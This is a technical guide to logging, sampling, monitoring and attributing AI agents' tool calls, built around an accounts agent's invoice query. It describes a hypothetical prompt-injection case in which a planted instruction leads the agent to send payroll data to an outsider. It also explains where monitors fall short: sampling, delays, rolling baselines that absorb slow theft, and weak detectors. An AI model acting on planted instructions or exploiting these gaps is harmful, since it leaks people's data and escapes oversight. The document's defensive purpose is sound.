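Microsoft has also introduced log events for agents. *Control 3.1*, a third-party guide to auditing Copilot, lists `AIInvokeAgent` and `AIExecuteTool` among them. Judging by their names, they probably record individual tool calls, but a company should test them before relying on them. In July 2025, before the full fix, Microsoft's documentation already said that the logs would include references to the resources Copilot accessed. Datadog Security Labs later found that some changes to agents' settings in Copilot Studio did not produce the log events that Microsoft had documented. A simple test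 is to ask the assistant to use a known file in several different ways and check that the file appears in the log every time.

### Following a value from one call to another

Knowing what the agent read doesn't establish what it did with it. Ana's agent sent an email to Norbury Paper, and an investigator may want to know where the address came from. The simplest method is to search the earlier records for it:

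```
call_8Rk2  query_database  result     rows[0].email = "accounts@norbury.example"
call_8Rk7  send_email      arguments  to[0]         = "accounts@norbury.example"
```

This is part of provenance, the record of where data came from and what it was later used for. Wang and colleagues argue that tool-using agents need provenance for each argument in a tool call, because a legitimate tool can do harm if one value comes from the wrong source. An ordinary log may show that an agent retrieved a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model. The order of the calls doesn't reveal the source either, since the agent may have ignored the page.

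Searching for matching values works well when the value is distinctive, the agent copied it unchanged, and it appears in only one earlier place. Email addresses, invoice numbers and bank account numbers often meet these conditions. If the Norbury address had also appeared in the file with the standard wording, perhaps in a sample letter, the search would find two possible sources and wouldn't show which one the agent used. A value such as "30" would match in many places in the log.

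A missing match can be just as useful. If the email also went to an address that appears in neither the earlier results nor the instructions, the model made it up, assembled it from parts, or obtained it from a source that the log doesn't cover.

Matching gets harder as the agent changes the data. The email to Norbury might contain these details:

| In the email | In the query result | What a search finds |
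|---|---|---|
| accounts@norbury.example | The same address | An exact match |
| "18 September" | `2026-09-18` | A match, once the software converts dates to one format |
| "2,960.00 in total" | `1840.00` and `1120.00` | No match, but someone can check the sum |
| "We will settle the oldest invoices first" | The due dates | No match |

A simple search won't find a total the agent calculated, because the total never appears in the query result. An investigator could add up invoices until some combination gives the right figure, but twelve invoices allow 4,095 combinations, and the wrong one may match by chance. In this case the email was for Norbury, so the investigator only has to add up Norbury's invoices.

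When a sentence is a paraphrase, a person or another model has to judge whether it came from the due dates. Wang and colleagues call such a link "inferred" and want the record to label it that way, so that nobody mistakes a judgement for something the software observed.

A file can influence a query without sharing any text with it. If a planted instruction in the wording file leads the agent to query the payroll table, the SQL may not contain any words from the file, and a search for matching values would then miss the connection. Showing that the file caused the query takes other methods, such as running the task again without the file.

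A company can also record links while the agent works, which avoids some of the guesswork. For instance, the harness could let the model refer to an earlier result instead of copying the address:

```
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {
   "to": [{"from_call": "call_8Rk2", "field": "rows[0].email"}],
   "body": "..."}}
```

The harness would fill in the address just before it sends the email. The log would then record where the address came from, and the address couldn't change between the query and the email. But this works only for values that the agent uses unchanged, so it wouldn't cover the body of the email, which the model still has to write.

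A survey by Wang and colleagues describes several more general systems. Agent-Sentry tracks where the values in sensitive arguments come from. CaMeL separates the plan for a task from the data the agent reads, and restricts what the data can influence. Fides labels information by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and enforces rules about where it may go. NeuroTaint examines such flows of information after the run. Of these four, only CaMeL had passed peer review when the survey appeared.

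Labels are also limited when a model rewrites what it reads. Once the wording file and the twelve invoices are in the model's context, a cautious system has to assume that any of them could have shaped the next sentence, so it would label the whole email as derived from all of them. That label is a sensible basis for blocking a risky message, but it doesn't help with the supplier's complaint, for which the text of the email is still better evidence.

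## How often are calls logged, and what do call rates reveal?

A company that says it logs its agents' tool calls "continuously" may mean that it records every call, that the records arrive quickly, or only that its agents call tools all day. Completeness and speed are independent, so a company might record every call but receive the records half an hour late, or receive records within seconds but discard nine out of ten.

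### Sampling

Companies discard records mainly to save on storage and processing, but they save little when results are small. The full record of Ana's query, with all twelve invoices, takes up about 2.5 kilobytes, so a million such records a day would fill a little under a terabyte a year. If results averaged 50 kilobytes, as with long documents, the same number of calls would fill about 18 terabytes a year.

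Recording the message history takes much more space than recording only the tool calls, because each request to the model repeats the conversation so far. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, one at a time, and each returns 5 kilobytes. The results take up 500 kilobytes on the tool-call spans. The histories of the 101 model requests contain 5,050 copies of those results, which take up about 25 megabytes, unless the harness summarises older turns. A company that records these histories would save far more space by storing each result once than by discarding half of its calls.

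A company that wants fewer records can sample them, keeping a subset to represent the rest. According to *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide by the vendor Uptrace, OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default, so a company that samples has chosen to do so.

How a company chooses which call records to keep matters as much as the share it keeps. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its call records, and one of its agents reads a file containing a planted instruction and follows it. The agent lists the database's tables, queries the payroll table, writes the salaries to a file and emails that file to an outsider, making five calls in total.

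| Method | Chance of keeping all five calls | Chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Sample each call independently | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 |
| Sample whole traces | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both methods keep half a call per sequence on average, so they take up the same space. Independent sampling leaves some record of the theft more often, but four times out of five that record is a single call. An investigator who finds only the `read_file` call has no reason to look further. Whole-trace sampling keeps all five calls one time in ten and none of them otherwise.

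OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes head sampling, the usual way to keep traces whole. The software decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, using only the trace ID and the desired percentage, so the harness and the tool server reach the same decision about Ana's query. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that a program make its own decision only at the start of a trace and otherwise follow the decision of the program that called it. The last two digits of the `traceparent` string in Ana's request pass on that decision. If the harness omits the string, the tool server starts a separate trace with its own 10% chance of being kept, and both records of her query survive in only 1% of cases.

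Head sampling can't favour suspicious traces, because the software decides which traces to keep before the agent has done anything. In tail sampling, a program called a collector holds a trace's spans in memory and decides once most or all of them have arrived, so the company can keep every trace with an error, a refused call or a query on the payroll table, and a small share of the rest. But this only works for trouble that someone anticipated. If every call in the theft succeeded, a rule that keeps traces with errors wouldn't preserve its trace.

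Tail sampling also works poorly for long agent runs. By default, Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* waits 30 seconds after a trace's first span before deciding whether to keep it. Ana's task might finish in that time, unless the harness has to wait for her to approve the email. An agent that works for 40 minutes will still be near the start. SigNoz, a monitoring vendor, warns that if more traces arrive than the collector can hold, it drops the oldest without evaluating them. SigNoz also suggests limiting trace size to protect the collector's memory, but an agent's oversized trace may be the one worth keeping. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), all of a trace's spans must reach the same collector, which is hard to arrange if another company runs the tool server.

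A random sample of calls is usually enough for performance monitoring. If 2% of an agent's 100,000 calls fail, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimated failure rate between 1.7% and 2.3%. Grafana Labs' *Sampling* recommends sampled data for monitoring aggregate performance and health, but notes that it doesn't give a complete picture.

An audit is different because it often concerns one particular call, which a 10% sample will miss nine times out of ten. Sampling can still reveal a repeated offence. If the theft happened in 20 separate traces, a 10% sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. But to investigate the supplier's complaint about a single email, the company needs a record of every call.

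Most companies can probably log every call. A million tool calls a day is about twelve a second, or four traces a second if each trace covers one task of three calls. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and advises against it at tens of small traces a second or fewer, or where regulation prohibits dropping data. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling model and agent calls at all. A company with more traffic could keep a short event for every call and sample only the detailed traces.

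### How soon a record arrives

The Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude, exports no telemetry until a developer turns it on. It then sends traces and log events every 5 seconds and metrics every 60 seconds.

Cloud audit logs take longer to arrive. CloudTrail records activity in accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about 5 minutes after a call, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. According to *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, on AWS's site for China, logs typically arrive within 15 minutes.

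Monitors that use a model to review an agent's work can take longer still. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. OpenAI reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs in five months and that none had triggered its highest severity level. The absence of such alerts is hard to interpret without knowing how many serious cases the monitor would miss.

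Ana's query ran in 141 milliseconds, but the model also needs time to produce each call. At an assumed pace of one call every three seconds, agents could do this much before a record arrives:

| Record | Delay | Calls by one agent | Calls by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, traces and events | 5 seconds | 2 | 170 |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, metrics | 60 seconds | 20 | 2,000 |
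| CloudTrail, average | 5 minutes | 100 | 10,000 |
| CloudTrail, China | 15 minutes | 300 | 30,000 |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | 30 minutes after completion | 600 | 60,000 |

The last column matters because companies can run many agents in parallel, as the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face showed. The last row understates the delay, because the first call in an hour-long interaction may go unreviewed for 90 minutes.

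These delays don't matter if the supplier complains the next day, but even a 5-second delay is too long to stop the email. The harness or gateway can only stop it by checking the call before running it.

If the export destination is unreachable, the Agent SDK by default drops the records without reporting an error to the application, and the agent keeps running. Killing the process also loses any records waiting for the next export. Comparing the exported records with the database's log would reveal any missing queries.

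AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that CloudTrail's log files don't list events in the order of the calls, so software that looks for suspicious sequences has to sort them and allow for late arrivals. By default, CloudTrail also leaves out data events, which include reads of individual stored files. If Ana's company kept its standard wording in a file in AWS storage, the log would not show the agent reading it unless someone had turned on data events.

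### Baselines for call rates

A call rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that agent. Fifty database queries an hour could be routine for Ana's agent but alarming for one that books meeting rooms. Software can compare new activity with a baseline, which is a description of the agent's usual behaviour.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises companies to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how often it selects each tool and how often it hands work to a person. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) suggests also including the usual tools for each user and role, the usual sequences of calls, data volumes and times of access.

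A two-week baseline may be too short for an accounts agent. A baseline from 1 to 14 October contains no month-end, so the agent's busiest legitimate day would look like an attack. AWS recommends updating baselines on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones, because a fixed baseline will eventually flag every day as abnormal. However, if someone increases the volume of stolen data slowly enough, rolling updates will make the theft part of the baseline, a risk AWS doesn't mention.

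Four kinds of deviation are worth looking for, and each has innocent explanations:

| Deviation | Example for Ana's agent | Innocent explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst for the agent | 300 calls in ten minutes | Month-end; a retry loop | A hijacked agent |
| Burst for one tool | 80 emails instead of the usual four | A price notice to all suppliers | Data going to outsiders |
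| First use of a tool | A shell command | A new feature | A way around a refused query |
| Unusual order | A file read, then a payroll query, then an email | A question about a pay slip | A planted instruction |

According to AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, the company's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, flags an agent that calls a service for the first time, at an unusual hour or from an unexpected location. For groups of agents, AWS also recommends baselines for how often they message each other and which agents communicate with which.

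Call counts also miss theft that takes only one call, such as `SELECT * FROM invoices`. Rows or bytes returned are a better measure for database tools. If the company samples its traces, it should count calls before sampling, which otherwise has a 90% chance of dropping a burst within one trace.

### How well anomaly detection works in tests

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested whether software could distinguish attacked sessions from normal ones by their tool calls. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The attacks altered the calls' arguments, the tools' responses, or both. Some detectors received only metadata (the tool's name, the response's length and a number derived from the arguments), while others received the argument and response text.

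Zavrak mainly reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. The metadata detector scored 0.64, and the detectors with access to the text scored between 0.89 and 0.975. The best of these caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of normal ones, while others wrongly flagged up to 19%.

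This is strong evidence that payloads help detect attacks, but weaker evidence that call rates don't, because the attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged and the metadata didn't include the times of the calls. The study also shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata score rose to 0.90 because the detector had learned which tools went with which task. Even with the text, one detector caught only 37% of the 57 sessions in which the attacker changed only the arguments, for example by substituting a file path.

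Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, did include timing. Shavit, who works at the security company Silverfort, combined logged agent runs into sessions of about 51 calls for twelve invented users, each with a typical mix of tasks and a typical pace. The detectors learned how often each tool appeared, how much its arguments varied and how the calls were spaced. With each detector set to flag 5% of normal calls, they caught these shares of the bad ones:

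| Detector | Another person takes over | The user's behaviour shifts gradually | A planted instruction adds calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the same session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Check against a plan for the task | 5% | 5% | 76% |

Random flagging would catch 5%, so the baselines did only slightly better than chance. The same-session baseline starts scoring at the twentieth call, so it would never score Ana's task, which has three. The invented users may be easier or harder to tell apart than real ones, so the exact percentages may not hold for real users.

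In the plan check, a model derives a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent reads anything. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. This works well against planted instructions because the calls they trigger don't fit the request. It fails when another person takes over, because the model then derives new plans from that person's requests.

For Ana's request, the plan would include `query_database`, so a payroll query would pass unless the plan also restricted the arguments. In Shavit's tests, 61% of plan steps did not restrict arguments. The strictest version of the check cut the share of successful attacks from 46% to 3% but flagged 40% of legitimate tasks. Both results come from replays of an older model's runs. In a small trial with a newer model, the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so the check had no attacks to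 stop.

Results for detecting ordinary failures are uneven too. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests software that warns of a failing task while the agent is still working. The target was to raise false alarms on at most 10% of successful tasks. The software caught 84% of failures on one benchmark but at most 25% and 31% on two others. In 25 of 48 experimental runs, it never raised an alert.

### The false-alarm calculation

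A company can't work out from AUROC alone how many alerts its staff will have to read. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that this requires a specific threshold and a specific unit, such as a call or a session. The number of alerts also depends on how rare harmful calls are.

Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That detector would be far better than any in the tests above.

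| | Calls | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven full-time analysts. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 111,000.

Human review only partly solves this. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced security analysts recognise 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If those rates held here, the analysts would recognise about eight of the nine real alerts and mistakenly pursue 200 to 300 harmless ones. Their accuracy might also fall after the first few hundred alerts.

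To limit the load from alerts, AWS recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for security alerts. This sorting keeps an alert about a slow database from hiding one about a payroll query, but it doesn't make the security alerts more accurate.

### Scoring sessions instead of calls

The usual proposal for reducing these false alarms is to score whole sessions instead of single calls. At 20 calls per session, a million daily calls make 50,000 sessions. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would raise 50 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

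A combination of unusual calls in one session is better evidence than the call rate. Ana's agent might read an external file, query a table for the first time, and write to a new address. If each of these happened in one legitimate session in a hundred, and they were independent, all three would occur together in one legitimate session in a million. They aren't entirely independent, since a new kind of task may involve all three, but the combination is still much more suspicious than any one of them.

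This saving depends on the software weighing a session's calls together and applying a threshold to the session as a whole. If it instead flags a session whenever it flags any of the session's 20 calls, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per call becomes about 2% per session. Analysts would then have nearly 1,000 falsely flagged sessions to review each day, about as much work as before.

A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more leaks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that examines the model's internal activity for signs that an agent is about to leak information. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. A threshold set per episode flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught 26% of the leaking episodes by the first leak.

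A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session is not yet realistic either. Zavrak's best detector scored whole sessions and had a 7% false-alarm rate, which would produce about 3,500 false alerts a day at this company.

The other drawback is that Zavrak's detector works only after the session has ended, when the email has already been sent. This is common. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent logs, compares nine studies of anomaly detection. The detectors in six of them give one verdict for the whole run, and only four can work while the agent is still running.

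A company can use session scores to choose which records people should read, and a separate check to block dangerous calls before they run. Shavit's results suggest that this check can interrupt less work if it skips calls that only read the user's own data. Skipping them cut the share of legitimate tasks with a flag from 40% to 32%, and the check still stopped just as many attacks at the harmful step. For Ana's agent, that would mean letting the invoice query through and checking the email. Web page fetches still needed a check because their addresses can carry data out.

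## How is a tool call tied to the person it was made for?

When a monitor flags an agent's query on the payroll table, an investigator has to find out who the agent ran it for. OpenTelemetry's conventions for tool-call spans don't include an attribute for the user, so unless the company has added one, the investigator has to find the name elsewhere. The credential the agent used for the call may contain it. If not, the investigator needs a correlation ID, an identifier that several programs copy into their logs, to link the query to a log that contains the name.

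Often neither is available. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They use the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass every authentication check but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. This overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments also falls outside the 28%.

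### Four identity arrangements

Ana's company can give its agent access to the invoices in four ways. Each leaves a different entry for the same query, shown here without the SQL:

```
Shared service account      09:14:02.951  account=svc-tools
Impersonation               09:14:02.951  account=ana
Delegation                  09:14:02.951  account=ana  actor=accounts-agent
Agent identity, user field  09:14:02.951  account=accounts-agent  user_field=ana
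```

With a shared service account, the tool server logs in as `svc-tools` no matter who is asking. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, because the database needs only one account. An auditor can show that the query came from the tool server, or from someone else who had its password. The database also applies the shared account's permissions to every query, so the agent could show Ana invoices that she isn't allowed to open.

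With impersonation, the agent uses a credential that identifies Ana. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines impersonation as an arrangement in which one party has another's rights in some context and is indistinguishable from that party there. The advantage is that the database applies Ana's own permissions. But the auditor can't tell whether Ana or the agent ran the query. As Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* puts it, the log can make it appear that "user X did Y". That is unfair to Ana if the agent did something she never requested.

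Some tokens used for impersonation contain a `client_id` that identifies the program that requested the token. If the tool server logs both the user and this ID, the auditor can see that the request came through the harness.

With delegation, the credential identifies both Ana and the agent. The auditor can show that the agent made the call and that the company's authorization server, which issues credentials, had allowed the agent to act for Ana.

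In the last arrangement, the agent logs in under its own identity and the harness adds Ana's name as ordinary data. The auditor can show which agent ran the query, but Ana's name is only as reliable as the harness. If the harness mixes up two conversations, it will send the wrong name and the database won't detect the error. The agent's account also needs permission for everything any of its users might request.

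| Arrangement | Does the entry identify the agent? | Does it identify the person? | Whose permissions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | No | No | The tool server's |
| Impersonation | Only if it includes the client ID | Yes, but not whether she acted herself | Ana's |
| Delegation | Yes | Yes, if the authorization server is reliable | Ana's, with any limits on the agent |
| Agent identity, user field | Yes | Yes, if the harness is reliable | The agent's |

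None of these entries proves that Ana wanted this particular query. A record of her approval would be stronger evidence. Auth0, which sells identity software, describes a procedure in which the agent's software requests permission from the authorization server, which then sends a notification to the user's phone. The agent gets a token only if the user approves. If Ana's company used this procedure for emails to suppliers, the authorization server's log could show the request, her approval and the issuing of the token. Auth0 recommends reserving such approvals for actions such as exporting customer data or sending money, because asking about every step would slow the work.

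### Delegation step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account without giving it their password. The program gets a token, which it presents with its requests. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which contain named fields, or claims, and usually a signature from the server that issued them. RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange existing tokens for a new one. For Ana's query, the exchange could run like this:

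1. Ana signs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies her. This is the subject token.
2. The harness obtains another token that identifies the agent. This is the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server and specifies where it wants to use the new token.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a `may_act` claim that identifies the agent as permitted to do so.
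5. The authorization server issues a token that identifies both of them.
6. The harness sends this token with the tool call. The tool server checks it and records both identities.

The request in step 3 would contain these parameters:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
audience           = accounts-tools
scope              = invoices.read
subject_token      = (Ana's token)
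subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
actor_token        = (the agent's token)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The token that comes back, once decoded, could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "accounts-tools",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {"sub": "accounts-agent"},
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "iat": 1791191640,
  "exp": 1791191940,
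  "jti": "tok_71c4"
}
```

The top-level `sub` (subject) identifies the person the agent is working for, and the `sub` inside `act` (actor) identifies the agent. The token works only at the accounts tool server (`aud`) and only for reading invoices (`scope`). The authorization server (`iss`) issued it at 09:14:00, and it expires five minutes later. The last claim, `jti`, is the token's ID.

The actor token is optional. If the harness leaves it out, the authorization server can't issue a delegation token, but it can still issue an impersonation token, which has Ana as the subject and no `act` claim. Anyone who later examines the call may then be unable to tell that an agent was involved. Even when the harness sends an actor token, RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide whether the issued token identifies both Ana and the agent. A company can find out which arrangement it has by decoding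 one of its own tokens.

The exchange also creates no lasting connection between the old tokens and the new one. If Ana reports her laptop stolen at 09:15 and the company cancels her token, the agent's token will keep working until 09:19 unless the company has arranged for cancellations to carry over. RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to include the old one's ID, so an investigator who wants to know which sign-in led to `tok_71c4` may need the authorization server's log. RFC 8693 also warns that if the server doesn't authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

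A scope such as `invoices.read` covers every invoice in the table, not just Ana's twelve overdue ones. Surapani and colleagues' main criticism of current tokens is that they represent permission to use an operation but not the task that justifies it. An auditor can use this token to show that the agent was entitled to read invoices on Ana's behalf, but not that her request called for any particular invoice.

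### What a second agent adds

Suppose that the accounts agent doesn't send the email itself but passes the job to a mail agent. It calls the mail agent with a token in which Ana is the subject and the accounts agent is the actor. The mail agent then exchanges this token, together with its own actor token, for one that the mail tool server accepts:

```
{
  "aud": "mail-tools",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "mail.send",
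  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "accounts-agent"}
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each nested one identifies an earlier actor. Here, the mail agent is sending the email, the accounts agent gave it the job, and both are working for Ana. If there were a third agent, the authorization server would add another `act` around these two.

RFC 8693 restricts how programs may use this history. When the mail tool server decides whether to allow the email, it must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". So if the company discovers that someone has hijacked the accounts agent, the mail tool server isn't supposed to treat that agent's appearance deeper in the token as a reason to refuse the email. The authorization server can refuse earlier, when the mail agent presents a token for exchange,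 because the accounts agent is still the current actor in that token.

The history is useful to an auditor only if it is complete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the path across several exchanges. If the authorization server dropped the inner `act` from the example, the token would still be valid, and Ana would appear to have used the mail agent directly. RFC 8693 also doesn't specify whether an agent that makes two exchanges should appear twice, so the number of layers may not match the number of agents involved.

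Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to handle the path. Some disclose all the actors, others only some of them or only the current one, and there are declared and verified versions. A company may prefer to disclose less so that outsiders don't learn how its agents are organised, but an auditor at the receiving company then gets a shorter history.

Surapani and colleagues also review Human Delegation Provenance, a proposal in which each agent adds a signed entry to a chain that begins with the human's authorisation. Anyone with the right public key and the session identifier can check the chain later, without contacting the authorisation server. The reviewers found that such designs had been tested only as prototypes and within single organisations. They also note that a signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated a task, but not that Ana intended the particular email that resulted.

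### Correlation IDs and where they disappear

The token identifies Ana at the tool server, but the investigator may start from the database's log, where her name is often missing. Three identifiers could connect the logs:

| Identifier | Created by | In the harness log | In the tool server log | In the database log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | Harness | Yes | If the harness sends it | If the tool server adds it to the SQL |
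| Conversation or session ID | Harness | Yes | If the harness sends it separately | If the tool server adds it to the SQL |
| Token ID | Authorization server | If the harness records it | If the tool server records it | Not if the tool server uses its own account |

The trace ID can stay the same along the whole path. It travels in the `_meta` part of an MCP request, and the July 2026 version of MCP fixes the names of the three keys programs can use there: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a developer who writes `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead. Software that looks for `traceparent` won't find the ID, and the logs will no longer connect.

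The `baggage` key can contain other values, so the harness could use it to send the conversation ID or Ana's user ID. But these values are unsigned, so they are no more reliable than the harness that wrote them. If an outside company runs the tool server, that company receives them.

The July 2026 version of MCP removed the session IDs that used to connect the harness's log to the tool server's. For tools that need to keep information between calls, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that the tool return an identifier, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model then includes as an argument in its next call. An investigator can use this identifier to connect the calls, but only if the company records arguments.

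MCP requests also have their own ID, such as the `"id": 42` in Ana's request, but it may not last for the whole tool call. If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the change list from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project requires the harness to resend the request under a new ID. A tool server may also need the user to answer a question such as "Delete 3 files?" before it can finish. It then returns the question, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer. In both cases, one tool call by the model leaves two entries at the tool server.

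Token IDs disappear for a different reason. If a company uses MCP's authorization rules, the harness has to send a token with every HTTP request, so the tool server can record the user each time. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) prohibits the tool server from passing that token on. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that otherwise every server in a chain could reuse a credential it was only meant to pass along. The tool server therefore needs its own credential for the next program. If it uses `svc-tools` for the database, the database doesn't receive Ana's name.

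The tool server could instead use token exchange to get a second token, which would still identify Ana but have a new ID, if the database or the service in front of it accepts such tokens. Each token works at only one tool server, so Ana's three calls could involve three tokens if the tools run on different servers. The harness may need another token if a tool server rejects a call because the token's scope is too narrow. Dissanayaka points out that each such extension of permission is an event an auditor can examine.

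Tool servers should log the token's ID but not the token itself. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use until they expire.

Some calls have no user token. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules for it cover HTTP connections. A tool server that runs on the same machine as the harness and communicates with it directly is supposed to take its credentials from the machine's settings, which might contain one key shared by all users.

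A company can also create its own correlation ID. Auth0 recommends giving each agent run an ID and attaching it to the approval request, the agent's logs and its calls to outside services. The ID links these records even when tokens change, but it can only help trace what happened inside an outside service if the company running that service records the ID and shares its logs.

### Joining three logs

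Suppose that the company uses delegation between the harness and the tool server, and the shared account `svc-tools` between the tool server and the database. The tool server adds its trace and span IDs to the SQL as a comment. The three logs contain these entries for Ana's query, with the long IDs shortened:

```
HARNESS
09:14:02.871  trace=4b1f..83d4  span=9c3e..f648
              conversation=conv_5107  user=ana  call=call_8Rk2

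TOOL SERVER
09:14:02.902  trace=4b1f..83d4  span=5d20..c7a4  parent=9c3e..f648
              token=tok_71c4  sub=ana  actor=accounts-agent

DATABASE
09:14:02.951  account=svc-tools
              SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date FROM invoices ...
              /* trace=4b1f..83d4 span=5d20..c7a4 */
```

An investigator who starts from the database entry sees only `svc-tools`. The comment contains the span ID `5d20..c7a4`, which leads to the tool server's entry. That entry identifies Ana and the accounts agent. Its parent ID, `9c3e..f648`, leads to the harness's entry and from there to conversation `conv_5107`, where the investigator can read Ana's instruction.

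The trace ID alone would not be enough, because every call in Ana's task has the same one. If the agent had run two queries, the investigator would need the span IDs to tell them apart. The times provide a further check. The tool server received the call 31 milliseconds after the harness started it, and the database logged the statement 49 milliseconds after that. If the database entry were from 09:20, someone might have copied an old comment into a new query.

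Span IDs are unsigned plain text, so they are useful for finding entries but are weak evidence of who did something. The signed token that the tool server checked is stronger evidence that the call was made for Ana. Her name also appears in the harness's log, and the investigator should compare the two. If the harness had recorded `ana` but the token had identified her colleague Ben, the harness would probably have used one person's token in another person's conversation. A match is less conclusive, because the harness also requested the token.

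### Matching by time and account

If the tool server doesn't add the comment, the investigator has to look for a statement from `svc-tools` at about the right time. This works well when few agents use the account. Suppose the tool server takes 0.1 seconds to handle Ana's query, and every other agent on the account sends one query every three seconds, at random times. If the other agents together send r queries a second, a window of w seconds contains r × w of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−rw).

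The window has to be longer if the two clocks disagree. If either could be up to two seconds ahead of the other, the investigator has to search 4.1 seconds of the database's log.

| Other agents on the account | Other queries in 0.1 seconds | Chance that Ana's is the only one | Other queries in 4.1 seconds | Chance that Ana's is the only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 97% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 72% | 14 | about one in a million |
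| 100 | 3.3 | 4% | 137 | practically zero |

Real agents may be worse than this, because many run on a schedule and start together on the hour.

The SQL text can rule out many of the other queries. It doesn't help when two agents do the same job:

```
09:14:02.951  account=svc-tools  SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date ...
09:14:02.957  account=svc-tools  SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date ...
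```

One of these is Ana's query, and the other is from Ben, who asked the agent for the same list. An investigator who only wants to know which invoices Ana's agent received can use either entry, since the same query six milliseconds apart almost certainly returned the same rows. But if Ben had no right to see the invoices, the company needs to know which entry was his. The database connection may not show this either, because tool servers often reuse one connection for several users.

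Giving each agent its own database account narrows the search to one agent, but Ana and Ben may both be using that agent at the same time. The comment in the SQL identifies the individual call and takes much less work to set up than an account for every pair of agent and user.

### Standards in 2026

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but most documents written specifically for agents are drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes RFCs. A draft is an individual proposal, whichever company its authors work for, until a working group adopts it. The group may then develop it into a standard.

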